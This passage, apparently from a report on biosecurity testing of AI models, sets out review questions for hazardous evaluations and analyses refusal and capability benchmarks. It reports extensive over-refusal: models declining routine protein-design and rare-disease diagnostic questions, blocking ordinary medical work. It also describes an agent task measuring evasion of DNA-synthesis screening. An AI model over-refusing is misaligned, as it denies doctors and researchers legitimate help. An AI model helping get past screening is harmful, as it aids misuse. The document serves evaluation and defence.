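These objections apply strongly to sending every biology question to a full committee, but much less to a short screen that escalates only the tests likely to elicit hazardous detail. The screen would need clear criteria. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that federal agencies adopt objective, transparent criteria for identifying dangerous gain-of-function research, partly so that different reviewers can apply the same standard. An institution can adopt similar criteria for AI tests without waiting for federal policy to change. It needs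 a named person to receive proposals, two or three colleagues with relevant expertise, and a fixed set of questions.

### Six questions in order

The order matters because the first two questions can end a review before anyone writes a hazardous prompt.

1. What decision will the result inform? The team should name the decision, the person who will make it, and what that person would do after a high score and after a low one. If both scores lead to the same action, the result cannot justify hazardous content.

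2. Could a less hazardous measurement inform the same decision? The developer or a government institute may already have a usable result. Failing that, the team might learn enough from the model's documentation, from whether it refuses, or from a stand-in task. The substitute only has to be good enough for the decision named in the first answer, which is often a lower standard than the best possible measurement of the model.

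3. What is the worst answer the model could give? Reviewers should assume that its safeguards fail and that the answer is correct and complete. They can describe that answer by category, such as "a corrected laboratory procedure", without writing it out. They should then compare it with what a person could readily find elsewhere, remembering that a compilation of public facts may be new. Multiple-choice questions limit what the model can reveal, whereas an open-ended conversation sets no such limit. If the model can use tools, reviewers also need to ask what it could do.

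4. Who will see the answer? The obvious readers are the graders, but engineers may read the output while fixing a fault, and the model's provider may retain it for its own safety checks. If the team uses another company's model as an automated grader, that company receives the text too. The team should explain why each reader needs the full answer and cannot work from a score.

5. Where will the team keep the answer, and for how long? Reviewers should ask about logs, backups and shared folders as well as the main file. A team that needs only a score may be able to delete the answer as soon as a grader has assessed it.

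6. What happens if the result is alarming? The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to record in advance the concrete steps they will take if their safeguards prove inadequate. An outside team cannot repair the model, so it needs a contact at the developer who can act. It also needs someone with the authority to stop the test, and an agreed way to describe the problem without sending a transcript by ordinary email. If nobody would be in a position to act on an alarming result, the reviewers should return to the first question.

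An approval covers the model, tools and types of question that the reviewers considered. If the team switches to a model without safeguards, for example, the worst answer the test could produce changes, so the team should ask for approval again.

### A constructed example: a hospital's literature assistant

In this fictional example, a teaching hospital is deciding whether to buy a commercial assistant that uses a language model to search and summarise medical papers for doctors and diagnostic laboratory staff. It also has to decide which staff may use the assistant and which settings to choose. The hospital's informatics team proposes a test with five components and has the vendor's written permission. The test involves no participants and no organisms, so no committee has to approve it, but the research director asks four people to review the proposal: an infectious disease physician, the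 biosafety officer, the information security officer and an engineer who works with language models.

The reviewers approve the over-refusal component. The team will ask the assistant 300 questions of the kind doctors bring to a medical library, including ordinary ones about diagnosing and treating serious infections, and count how often it declines. A high count could lead the hospital to change the settings or reject the product. The worst likely answer is bad medical advice, which nobody will act on during the test. The reviewers require only that the team remove patients' details from questions based on real cases.

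The reviewers also approve the part of the test that measures stated confidence. The assistant will answer questions that the team has already answered from published clinical papers, and will give its confidence in each answer as a percentage. If these figures are reliable, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Doctors need to know whether they can rely on the figures, and routine clinical questions are enough to find out. Questions about weapons or dangerous experiments would make the test more hazardous without helping the hospital decide.

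The reviewers return the component on recognising risky requests for revision. The team had planned to write 200 detailed dangerous requests and save the full replies. The reviewers accept the purpose, because the result will affect which staff get access. However, the list would be an attention hazard, and the replies could be worse. The reviewers ask for a smaller set of requests that describe a worrying aim only in general terms, mixed with harmless requests that sound similar. The assistant will label each request as acceptable, unacceptable or in need of human advice. Since a model may label a request as dangerous and answer it anyway, the team may also submit the requests directly and record whether the assistant refuses. Software must cut off each reply before any technical detail appears.

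The general laboratory troubleshooting component needs a smaller revision. Most of its problems come from the hospital's routine work, such as a contaminated culture or a diagnostic test whose control sample has failed. Troubleshooting skill could also help someone doing dangerous work, but the expected answers closely resemble those in a standard laboratory manual. A few problems involve growing a dangerous pathogen, which the hospital's laboratory does not do. The reviewers approve the component after having the team replace these with problems about harmless organisms. If technicians later try the assistant's advice at the bench, the biosafety committee may need to review that work. The ethics board would need to review a study that measured how well the technicians performed.

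The reviewers reject the fifth component, in which a microbiologist would question the assistant freely about a dangerous pathogen and grade the replies. The team argues that independent testing is valuable because developers disclose so little about their own tests. The reviewers agree, but they cannot find any hospital decision that depends on the result, since the hospital would keep the vendor's safeguards and restrict access whatever the microbiologist found. The questions have no fixed limit, so an answer could be very harmful, and the microbiologist's grade would confirm that it was correct. The hospital also has no secure system for storing such material.

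Doctors may still need to diagnose a patient infected with that pathogen, so the reviewers move questions about symptoms, isolation and treatment into the over-refusal component. They refer the team's wider concern to the vendor and suggest a specialist evaluator with secure facilities and an agreement with the developer. The application for the rejected component included twelve sample questions, and the information security officer removes them from the reviewers' email and the project's shared folder.

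## Testing what a model decides instead of what it can explain

The hospital's reviewers were willing to let the assistant label risky requests but not explain a dangerous pathogen. An explanation would have required the assistant to write far more before anyone could score the test. Before choosing a measurement, testers can rank most of the options by how much the model would have to write.

### Ranking measurements by what the model must produce

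| The model must produce | What the tester learns | Hazardous material the test needs or creates |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed accept-or-refuse token | Whether the model recognises a risk when someone asks it to judge | The request |
| A refusal or reply in free text | How the model treats an ordinary request | The request, plus the reply if the model complies |
| A multiple-choice answer | Whether the model can pick out a correct fact | The questions and their answer key |
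| A written explanation | Whether the model can put facts together and apply them | A new text, plus the expert's marks |
| A working artefact, such as a design or a program | Whether the output does its job | Something a person can use without understanding it |

Hazard rises down the table because each row requires more technical content to be written down. An accept-or-refuse token carries one bit of information, none of it about biology. The letter a model picks in a multiple-choice test carries almost as little information by itself, but scoring it requires an answer key, and the key to several hundred hazardous questions is a collection of verified facts. An explanation puts such facts in order and fills the gaps between them. A user who has a working artefact no longer needs to follow the explanation.

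Tests lower in the table do not replace those above them. A model may be able to answer every multiple-choice question correctly and still refuse to discuss any of them, so a developer who wants to know how a product responds to the public has to test refusals, whatever else it measures.

When a model replies in free text, the tester needs only enough of the reply to see whether it is a refusal, but a model that complies will write the whole answer unless something stops it. The tester then has a written explanation that the test didn't require, so a refusal test keeps its low place in the ranking only if the tester controls the replies.

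### The same tasks in two framings

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) applies the approaches in the first two rows of the table to one set of tasks. The benchmark tests AI agents, which are models that can open files, run software and work through a problem in stages. Fourteen experts adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and wrote 46 fictional tasks that resemble real research but conceal a hazard in the attached data. The agent has to analyse the data to find the hazard.

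The team keeps the full set under restricted access and has published one pair of tasks as an example. In the hazardous task, a user wants help producing and purifying a protein, and only the sequence file shows that the protein is a toxin. In the routine task, a user asks for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as in published work on antivenoms.

In the direct framing, the agent receives the task as an ordinary user would send it. The run counts as an acceptance if the agent attempts an answer, and as a refusal if it declines or a provider-side filter blocks the request. A second model reads the run's record to decide whether the agent declined.

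In the meta framing, the researchers tell the agent that the task may or may not raise a biosecurity concern. The agent returns only a verdict, ACCEPT or REFUSE, with one or more reason codes from a fixed list. To pass a hazardous task, it must refuse and give at least one reason that a human reviewer also gave. To pass a routine task, it must accept and report no concern. A simple program can check these answers, so no person or other model has to read hazardous text to score them.

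The reason codes make the verdict more informative, because an agent can refuse a dangerous task for an irrelevant reason. But the rule would also pass an agent that refused and listed every code.

The test software saved a complete log of each run, including the agent's conversation and the output of its tools. An agent that works out what a concealed protein does may write that down before giving the short verdict REFUSE, so a tester who chooses the meta framing for safety also has to secure or discard the log.

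### Refusals that the model did not make

Wintermute and colleagues combined ten models from four providers with different agent software to make 16 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task three times, for a total of 5,136 runs, of which 4,627 yielded a verdict. In the direct framing, the configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

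The routine tasks contained many words such as "pathogen" that can trigger a safeguard, while the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. The results therefore do not mean that agents in everyday use refuse more innocent requests than dangerous ones. The benchmark is deliberately hard, and it shows how few hazards the agents and filters detected when the wording did not reveal them.

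Across the 16 configurations, refusal rates on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the surface wording of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because models that differed only in general strictness would also produce a high correlation, even if each of them separated the two kinds of task well. The configurations also share models and providers, so they are not independent. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks supports the inference better.

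In most configurations, the provider's filter blocked more tasks than the model refused. In the direct framing, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model refused another 4%. In the meta framing, with one of the two sets of agent software, the filter again blocked 40% and the model refused 20%. Blocked tasks never reach the model, so GPT-5.5 refused about a third of the tasks it received in this setup, compared with about 7% in the direct framing.

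A tester who overlooks the filter would credit GPT-5.5 with caution it did not show. The tasks the filter removes are also far from random, so testers can't use the remaining tasks to infer how the model would have judged the removed ones.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *RefusalBench*, a benchmark of protein-design requests. Of 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% had the same reason label, which suggests a few standard templates more than case-by-case reasoning. The researchers therefore treat their figures as describing the access route, meaning the model plus any filtering the provider adds. The same model may behave differently through another route. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report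 on their safeguards for each major way of offering a model rather than once per model.

Filters often leave a recognisable trace, such as a special stop code or a standard sentence. A tester can use this trace to count filter refusals and model refusals separately, and should publish both counts.

### What 46 tasks can show

GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok refused 13% of the hazardous tasks in the direct framing and 14.5% to 19.6% in the meta framing. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that agents find more threats when they have room to reason.

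Thirteen per cent of 46 tasks is six tasks. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* tasks is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For this result it is 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87/46), or 9.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 23%. The Wilson interval, which Weidener and colleagues prefer because it stays accurate near 0% and 100%, runs from 6% to 26%, and both ranges include 19.6%.

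Repeating each task three times adds less information than tripling the number of tasks, because an agent that overlooks a toxin once will often overlook it again. The margin of error would shrink to under 6 points if all 138 runs were independent, but if the three verdicts on each task always agreed, the tester would effectively have only 46 observations.

Because the agents saw the same tasks in both framings, a tester can also count the tasks on which the verdict changed. A rise from 13% to 19.6% is a net gain of three tasks. Even if three verdicts changed for the better and none for the worse, all three would go the same way by chance one time in four. GPT-5.5 also went from refusing 4% of routine tasks to refusing 20%, so the warning in the meta framing may simply have made the agent more likely to refuse any task.

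Repeating requests can also make a perfect score look more certain than it is. RefusalBench includes 15 requests that any well-designed model should refuse, and the researchers sent each one five times. Several models refused all 75, and the published confidence interval for their refusal rate starts at 95%. If the five replies to a request always agree, the effective sample size is 15 and the interval starts at about 80%.

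Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. Measuring a 13% rate to within 5 points would take about 174 tasks, and each extra task is another hazardous scenario to write and protect. Many decisions do not need that precision. If a buyer requires an agent to catch nine out of ten concealed hazards, an agent that catches six out of 46 has failed, and more scenarios would not change that result.

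### BioTIER's three sets of questions

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested something simpler: whether a model answers when a user asks directly for hazardous information, and whether it still answers when the question is innocent. The team, led from SecureBio, divided 542 prompts into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a narrow range of topics with the greatest potential for mass harm. Models should refuse these to all general users, with an exception for specially vetted safety testers.
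- Biomedical DURC (149 prompts) covers dual-use research of concern. Models should refuse the general public but could answer verified researchers.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, which models should always answer. Sixty of them are close to the boundary, such as general questions about virology or the history of weapons programmes.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and entered the set only by consensus. The specialists varied length, tone and directness so that a model could not score well by reacting to alarming words. They then used language models to look for gaps in coverage and wrote more prompts to fill them.

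The researchers sent each prompt to 52 models from ten developers, ten times per model. If the provider returned a stop code for a refusal or a content filter, the software recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller models, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A partial answer with warnings counted as an answer, while general information offered in place of the requested detail counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed on about 96% of the replies they judged.

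Refusal rates on the two hazardous sets ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, and no open-weight model reached 50%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Most of the harmless questions these two models refused were close to the boundary with hazardous ones.

On 2 July 2026 the team repeated the test on four models it had first examined in May. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the hazardous prompts, up from 45.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 dropped from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. No model's refusal rate on the harmless questions changed by more than about two points.

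SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes these as shifts over three months, the time the team took to finish the evaluation and the paper, but the repeat runs came only about five to seven weeks after the original ones. Gemini's results evidently shifted because Google added a filter. In May none of its refusals came from the provider's interface, and by July almost all of them did. The model's name had not changed, so a buyer relying on the May figure would have had no reason to suspect that it was out of date. Evaluators therefore need to report the test date and access route with each refusal rate.

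### What happens to the answers

The prompts in a refusal benchmark can be an attention hazard even though a refusal is harmless, and both teams restrict access to their full sets. The results can be sensitive too. Most of the 52 models in BioTIER answered every prompt on one hazardous theme, and Marshall and colleagues replaced the theme's name with a code.

The replies are a larger problem. BioTIER's two hazardous sets contain 398 prompts, so ten runs produce 3,980 replies per model. At a refusal rate of 5.6%, about 3,750 replies contain at least part of what the prompt requested. Even Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model, would have produced about 140 such replies. Marshall and colleagues explain how they scored the replies but do not say whether they kept or deleted them. Their method also sends each unblocked reply to graders from three companies.

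Scoring is safest when the tester never receives a reply. A tester who only wants to know whether a provider's filter is working needs just the stop code. For any reply the filter lets through, the tester can choose among three remedies.

Limiting the model's reply to a token, as in the meta framing, keeps hazardous content out of the reply. This suits questions about judgement, such as whether an agent can screen other people's requests. It is less suitable for predicting how a product will behave, because ordinary users do not begin by warning the model about biosecurity. Some models also write out their reasoning before the token, and that reasoning can contain the hazardous detail that the token omits.

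Truncation keeps the natural request and cuts the reply short. RefusalBench offers some evidence that a short opening is enough to tell whether a model refused. For its 15 most dangerous requests, a program looked for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of each reply, roughly 100 words. On a separate sample of 150 replies, the program agreed with a panel of three model judges 97.3% of the time, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the program had missed.

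Weidener and colleagues nevertheless stored the full replies privately. A tester who wants the safety benefit should limit the output length in the request, so that the model never generates the rest of the answer. A 100-word answer can still include the name of a key material, so the limit should be as low as the scoring allows.

A test that cuts replies off early would count a model as complying even if the model later stopped helping or a filter interrupted it halfway. Truncation also cannot show how much help a model gives. In RefusalBench, nine of 18 leading models often gave partial help with requests about dangerous proteins, adding caveats or leaving out important parts. BioTIER's graders also need the body of the reply, since they look for the requested information.

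Deleting the text after scoring lets the grader use all of this information, but the text still exists for a time, and copies may survive in backups or the provider's logs. Deletion also prevents researchers from rereading the text to correct scoring mistakes. In a follow-up experiment for RefusalBench, one of three judges gave a non-responsive label to 58% of the replies it read. The researchers looked at the replies, found long technical answers, and changed their definition of a refusal. If they had already deleted the text, they would have been left with the wrong labels.

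A tester can avoid most of that risk by first checking the grader on replies to harmless questions, which don't need to be deleted. For hazardous prompts, a low output limit should be the default. If partial help matters to the decision, the tester can collect full replies to a small sample of these prompts, grade them on a machine the team controls, and delete them once a second person has checked the scores.

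SecureBio plans to score the quality and safety of models' answers to BioTIER. The scores would make the benchmark more informative, because a wrong answer and a usable one currently count the same. They would also turn part of a refusal test into a test of written explanations. Security would have to improve because the hazardous text would have expert judgements attached.

### Over-refusal and who pays for it

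SecureBio calls over-refusal a "minority failure mode", which is accurate for BioTIER's harmless questions. Over-refusal looks like a bigger problem on RefusalBench, which consists of 47 groups of three protein-design requests. The requests in each group share a task but have different targets. One targets a human protein, another targets a protein from a pathogen of moderate or high concern, and the third targets a toxin or a protein from a select agent or similarly dangerous organism. Thirteen of the 19 models refused at most 6% of the requests about human proteins, while the other six refused between 32% and 92%.

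GPT-5.5 answered at least 98% of BioTIER's harmless questions and refused 58% of RefusalBench's. The type of request probably explains much of the difference, since BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, while RefusalBench asks for a design procedure. The same model could therefore answer most of a student's questions and refuse many of a protein engineer's.

A model that refused about 95% of all RefusalBench requests refused fewer than 30% of the openly hazardous prompts in BioTIER. Differences in how the model was accessed or a scoring error might explain the gap, but neither paper establishes the cause. Until the cause is known, a model's refusal rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rate on another.

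The overall refusal rate also doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. Weidener and colleagues therefore use Youden's J, which subtracts the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on dangerous ones. A model scores 1 if it refuses every dangerous request and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 had the highest J in the study, 0.787, after refusing 81.7% of the most dangerous group and 3.0% of the harmless group. The model that refused 95% of all requests scored 0.038. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused every request in the most dangerous group, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 33% in 4.6 to 77% in 4.7, which lowered J from 0.667 to 0.234.

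J depends heavily on what counts as dangerous. The requests about toxins and select agents in RefusalBench have a legitimate research purpose, so a laboratory that works on antitoxins may not want its model to refuse them. When the researchers used the 15 requests with no defensible purpose instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rose from 0.132 to 0.922. J also gives a missed danger and a mistaken refusal equal weight, which few biosecurity specialists would accept for the worst cases. Reporting the two rates separately avoids both problems. GovAI asks developers to publish the rate of mistaken refusals on harmless prompts alongside results for each category of biological risk.

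The drawback is clearest in medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 on eight sets of medical and biomedical questions. The model refused 17.4% of a set of US medical licensing questions and 41.5% of a set about microscope images of diseased tissue. Most of the refused licensing questions came from the first part of the exam, which covers basic science.

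Each case in one of the eight sets lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, while Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model from the same company, refused none. Many of the refused cases were inherited metabolic disorders of childhood, such as phenylketonuria, which have no evident connection to weapons. When the researchers removed a sentence that described the model as a clinical assistant and reran the refused cases, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them.

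Every refusal on the first attempt was a block at the provider's interface that returned no text, so a doctor using the same route would have received no answer. Anthropic's documentation describes a fallback in which Opus 4.8 handles such queries, but the interface did not list Opus 4.8 as the responding model for any of the study's 1,945 refusals.

Refusals do more damage when an agent works through several steps, because one refusal can end the whole job. If each of five steps had an independent 10% chance of refusal, only 59% of jobs would finish. Wintermute and colleagues stress that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a developer may reasonably choose to refuse some of them. Developers can also justify different refusal thresholds for a public assistant and a platform for verified scientists. But a developer that measures only dangerous requests will see the benefit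 of each new restriction without seeing how much routine work it blocks.

### Why a refusal says nothing about capability

The medical results also show that we can learn little from a refusal about what a model knows. Fable 5 answered 1,015 of the 1,273 licensing questions correctly, got 36 wrong and refused 222. Its score was 79.7% if refusals count as errors and 96.6% if they are excluded. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 79.7% to 97.2%, depending on how many of the 222 it got right.

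For the rare diseases, the same calculation puts the rate of naming the correct disease first between 0.4% and 99.7%. That range is too wide to be useful, so a developer would have no evidence for treating the near-total refusal as a sign of weak diagnostic ability.

Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that willingness to answer limits Fable 5 more than ability does. Their headline comparison is not quite fair because it compares Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer with other models' accuracy on nearly all of them. They have better evidence for the licensing questions. The three comparison models all answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused, so most of those questions were not especially difficult. That makes a score near the top of the range plausible, but the evidence comes from other models' answers, not from Fable 5's refusals.

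Compliance is no better a measure of ability, so Marshall and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on access to information, not a measure of uplift. Even that limit applies only to single, plainly worded requests in English. The team did not test longer conversations, other languages or attempts to get round the safeguards, any of which might get an answer to a request that BioTIER recorded as refused.

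A model may therefore refuse almost every hazardous request and still be highly capable. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, yet Anthropic acknowledged that without safeguards the model would probably match or exceed its predecessor in capabilities relevant to biological risk. If someone steals the model or gets past its filters, the danger depends on those capabilities.

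## Testing capability with stand-in tasks

A model's work on a dangerous task would itself be hazardous, so most public capability tests use a stand-in task that needs the same skill but is harmless or less harmful. Papers often call this a proxy.

Testers have several ways to step back from the hazard:

- **General laboratory skill.** The tester drops the dangerous subject and asks about everyday research. LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, includes questions about reading figures and finding faults in molecular biology protocols.
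- **A harmless organism.** The task stays the same, but the microbe or protein cannot hurt anyone.
- **Knowledge one step removed.** The questions cover what a person would learn before the hazardous fact, or alongside it.
- **One isolated step.** The model carries out a single stage of a longer process, often one that ordinary laboratories perform every day.

The more closely a stand-in task resembles the dangerous one, the better its score shows whether a model could do the real task, but the more useful its answers would be to an attacker. Designers try to avoid this trade-off by keeping the reasoning that the dangerous task requires and changing the facts.

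### How experts wrote and filtered WMDP

The best-documented attempt is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it publicly in *The WMDP Benchmark* because most earlier tests of hazardous knowledge were private. It is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of leading models, but its method still matters. The first version had 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,520 on biology and the rest on computer security and chemistry. A later version has 1,273 biology questions. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

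The biology team began with a chain of stages from idea to release, similar to the Frontier Model Forum's but with steps for testing an agent and learning from the results. Specialists then wrote questions about knowledge an attacker might need at these stages. They left out some areas they thought nobody should list in public. For the release stage, they relied mostly on the history of weapons programmes and added nothing about releasing pandemic agents.

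Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. General biology was at the bottom and instructions for making a weapon were at the top. WMDP's questions come from the middle level, which includes expert virology, and each should have one of three relationships to the top level:

- A **precursor** is something a person would have to learn first. Published research on enhancing pathogens, for example, comes before the design of new viruses.
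- A **neighbour** lies close to the boundary in a topic where some questions are harmless and others very sensitive, such as the synthesis of chemicals.
- A **component** is one part of a larger whole. The paper's example is a cyberweapon, which has several parts that a person must understand separately.

At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. Domain experts also flagged questions they considered sensitive, based on their own view of the risk, and the team immediately removed every flagged question. Since most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, two more experts reviewed each question in those fields. Outside lawyers helped the team check the question set against US export controls.

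The legal check could not have replaced the expert checks, because export rules exempt published information, which can still be an attention hazard. The expert checks covered each question separately but not the collection as a whole. Outside biosecurity experts advised on the choice of topics, which partly addresses this gap.

### Whether WMDP tracks what it left out

The filtering removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which the team kept private and used to check the public set. If WMDP is a good stand-in, a model's scores on the two sets should match. They matched for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, two openly downloadable models.

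Li and colleagues then applied "unlearning", training meant to delete a body of knowledge from a model. On the public biology questions, where guessing would score 25%, Zephyr's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%. Scores on the private questions fell to similar levels, and the team concluded that WMDP was a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

This check compares the stand-in directly with the material it represents, but the evidence is limited. It covers only two models, and with 122 questions, a score of 65% has a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points. Both question sets also came from the same writing process and used the same format.

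General knowledge of virology could also explain the match. The same unlearning cut Zephyr's score on an ordinary virology exam from 52.4% to 22.9% but hardly changed its score in college biology. Because the method removed knowledge of virology so broadly, scores on the public and private questions would probably have fallen together even if the two sets shared only their subject.

The comparison is also between two written tests, so it cannot show whether a model could use what it knows. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. That makes WMDP a rule-out test, which can show that a model lacks a capability but not that it is dangerous. Many of its biology questions came from open-access papers, so a model may also have memorised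 the answers.

Early results fit this reading. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of leading models, GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of WMDP questions correctly, yet trials of models from that period found no significant uplift compared with using the internet alone. Those models are long out of date, so the trials don't show that current models give no uplift.

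### Troubleshooting in the Virology Capabilities Test

Someone can know the facts of virology and still not know what to do when an experiment fails. In April 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues at SecureBio and other organisations published the Virology Capabilities Test to measure that practical skill. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover problems that arise in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged only about 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, even though they could use the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

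This test is much stricter than WMDP, where a score of 22% would be worse than guessing. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. An expert who misjudges one statement gets no credit for the question, so o3's score does not mean that it knew twice as much virology as the experts. Several generations of models have followed o3, so its score probably understates what current models can do.

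The test covers technique in general virology rather than the hazard itself. *ABC-Bench* and other recent papers cite it as evidence that models have expert-level knowledge, but choosing the right explanation for a failed experiment does not show that a model can carry out the next one.

### Agents that do the work

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on practical tasks. The team, mostly at SecureBio, set out seven principles for such a benchmark. It should measure skills that could help an attacker while limiting information hazards, and it should give the model the tools that agents normally have. Its tasks should cover a range of skills and correspond to steps on a path to harm. Scoring should be objective, and fast enough to keep up with new models. The designers should specify exactly which humans they compare the models with.

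ABC-Bench has three tasks. In the first, the agent divides a DNA sequence into short pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. In the second, it writes a program that makes a low-cost laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. Both are routine in molecular biology. The third is much closer to misuse because it measures whether an agent could get a DNA order past suppliers' screening, and the team withheld its prompt.

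The human comparison group consisted of biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Eight models attempted each task ten times, and both people and models could earn partial credit.

| Task | Mean expert score | Range of model scores | Models that refused every sample |
|---|---|---|---|
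| Dividing a DNA sequence | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.70 to 1.00 | None |
| Getting past screening | 0.22 (13 people) | 0.39 to 0.78 | Three |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 (9 people) | 0.51 to 1.00 | None |

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. That cannot be true of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the screening task, because they refused every sample. Claude Opus 4 refused 90%. The team had worded the prompt to hide its purpose, but these models recognised it. Refusals also affected the routine work. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score for dividing DNA is based only on the 42% of samples it answered.

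The median expert score was also easy to beat. On the first task, the published percentiles imply that five of the 12 experts scored about 0.75 or more, so for the mean to be 0.33, the other seven must have scored almost nothing. Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several submissions and point out that a biologist would normally use dedicated design software rather than write a program. Many of the low scores may therefore reflect poor programming more than poor knowledge of biology. The experts also worked from an earlier version of the instructions, which contained more hints than the models' version.

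Because the scores include partial credit, a tester cannot multiply the three of them to estimate how often an agent would complete all three steps. A robot program can earn marks for correct volumes and still fail because it incubates the DNA wrongly.

The team tested whether success on a computer carries over to the laboratory by having OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real robot. The materials were a commercial kit, the harmless test DNA supplied with it, and a standard plasmid. A human assistant sent the model photographs of the equipment and passed on any error messages. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA.

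Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. But success was more frequent at the bench than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because the model did not always check its own work in simulation, whereas the human assistant at the bench kept returning errors until the program ran. A stand-in task that requires an agent to work alone can therefore underestimate what the agent could do with a patient but inexpert user.

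### RAND's study of biological design tools

A general model could also help someone use specialised design software. Programs that predict how a virus might change, or that design new proteins, usually require expertise to run. In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents built on seven leading models could supply that expertise.

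In the first part, agents had to name a suitable program for a job. On 32 questions about what programs do, with no biological setting, six of the seven models scored above 80% when they could choose from a list of 53 programs. On 29 questions set in a risky biological scenario, many scores were between about 30% and 70%. Refusals and filters account for some of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The scenario questions were new, not the first set with context added, so the study cannot show how much of the drop the context caused.

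In the second part, agents operated two programs, and the tasks kept the hazard low in different ways. With EVEscape, which predicts mutations that could help a virus evade immunity, agents had to reproduce calculations from a published paper, so a correct answer contained no new information. With ESM3, which designs proteins, agents had to show that they could produce an altered version of a given protein. The researchers told the agents that this was a demonstration and did not test whether any design would function.

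The ESM3 task is especially useful because Lee and colleagues ran it with both a harmless target (green fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a marker) and a sensitive one (a surface protein from the influenza virus). Several models performed well on the fluorescent protein. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused to work on the influenza protein or were blocked by a filter, so their results with the harmless target are the only evidence of how well they can do the task.

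Among the models that attempted both, a more detailed prompt generally improved performance on the fluorescent protein and worsened it on the influenza protein. With influenza, agents often used only one of the two databases that held the necessary data, and this was their most common mistake. A tester who had seen only the fluorescent protein results would have overestimated how reliably these agents handle a more complicated target.

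Many failures also came from a single mistake that a user could have corrected. One model often gave up on ESM3 because it wrongly assumed that its computer was too weak. Like the robot experiment, this suggests that tests of agents working alone miss some of the help a person could get from them.

### The objection from traditional weapons agents

In December 2025 a team led by Gary Ackerman of the consultancy Nemesys Insights published three papers on building better biological benchmarks. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of leaving out the pathogens that states have used in weapons programmes. They argue that a model's training data about those pathogens differ in kind from its data about other pathogens. There is less public information about laboratory work with the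 plague bacterium than with *E. coli*, but far more about its history as a weapon. A model's abilities could therefore differ between the two, and evaluators cannot assume that they will be lower for the plague bacterium.

The argument is plausible. RAND's influenza result supports its general form, since how information about a target was organised affected how well AI agents handled it. But that result concerned the layout of two databases, and refusals by the strongest models complicate it. Neither study shows that a model's skill with a traditional weapons agent differs from its skill with a harmless relative.

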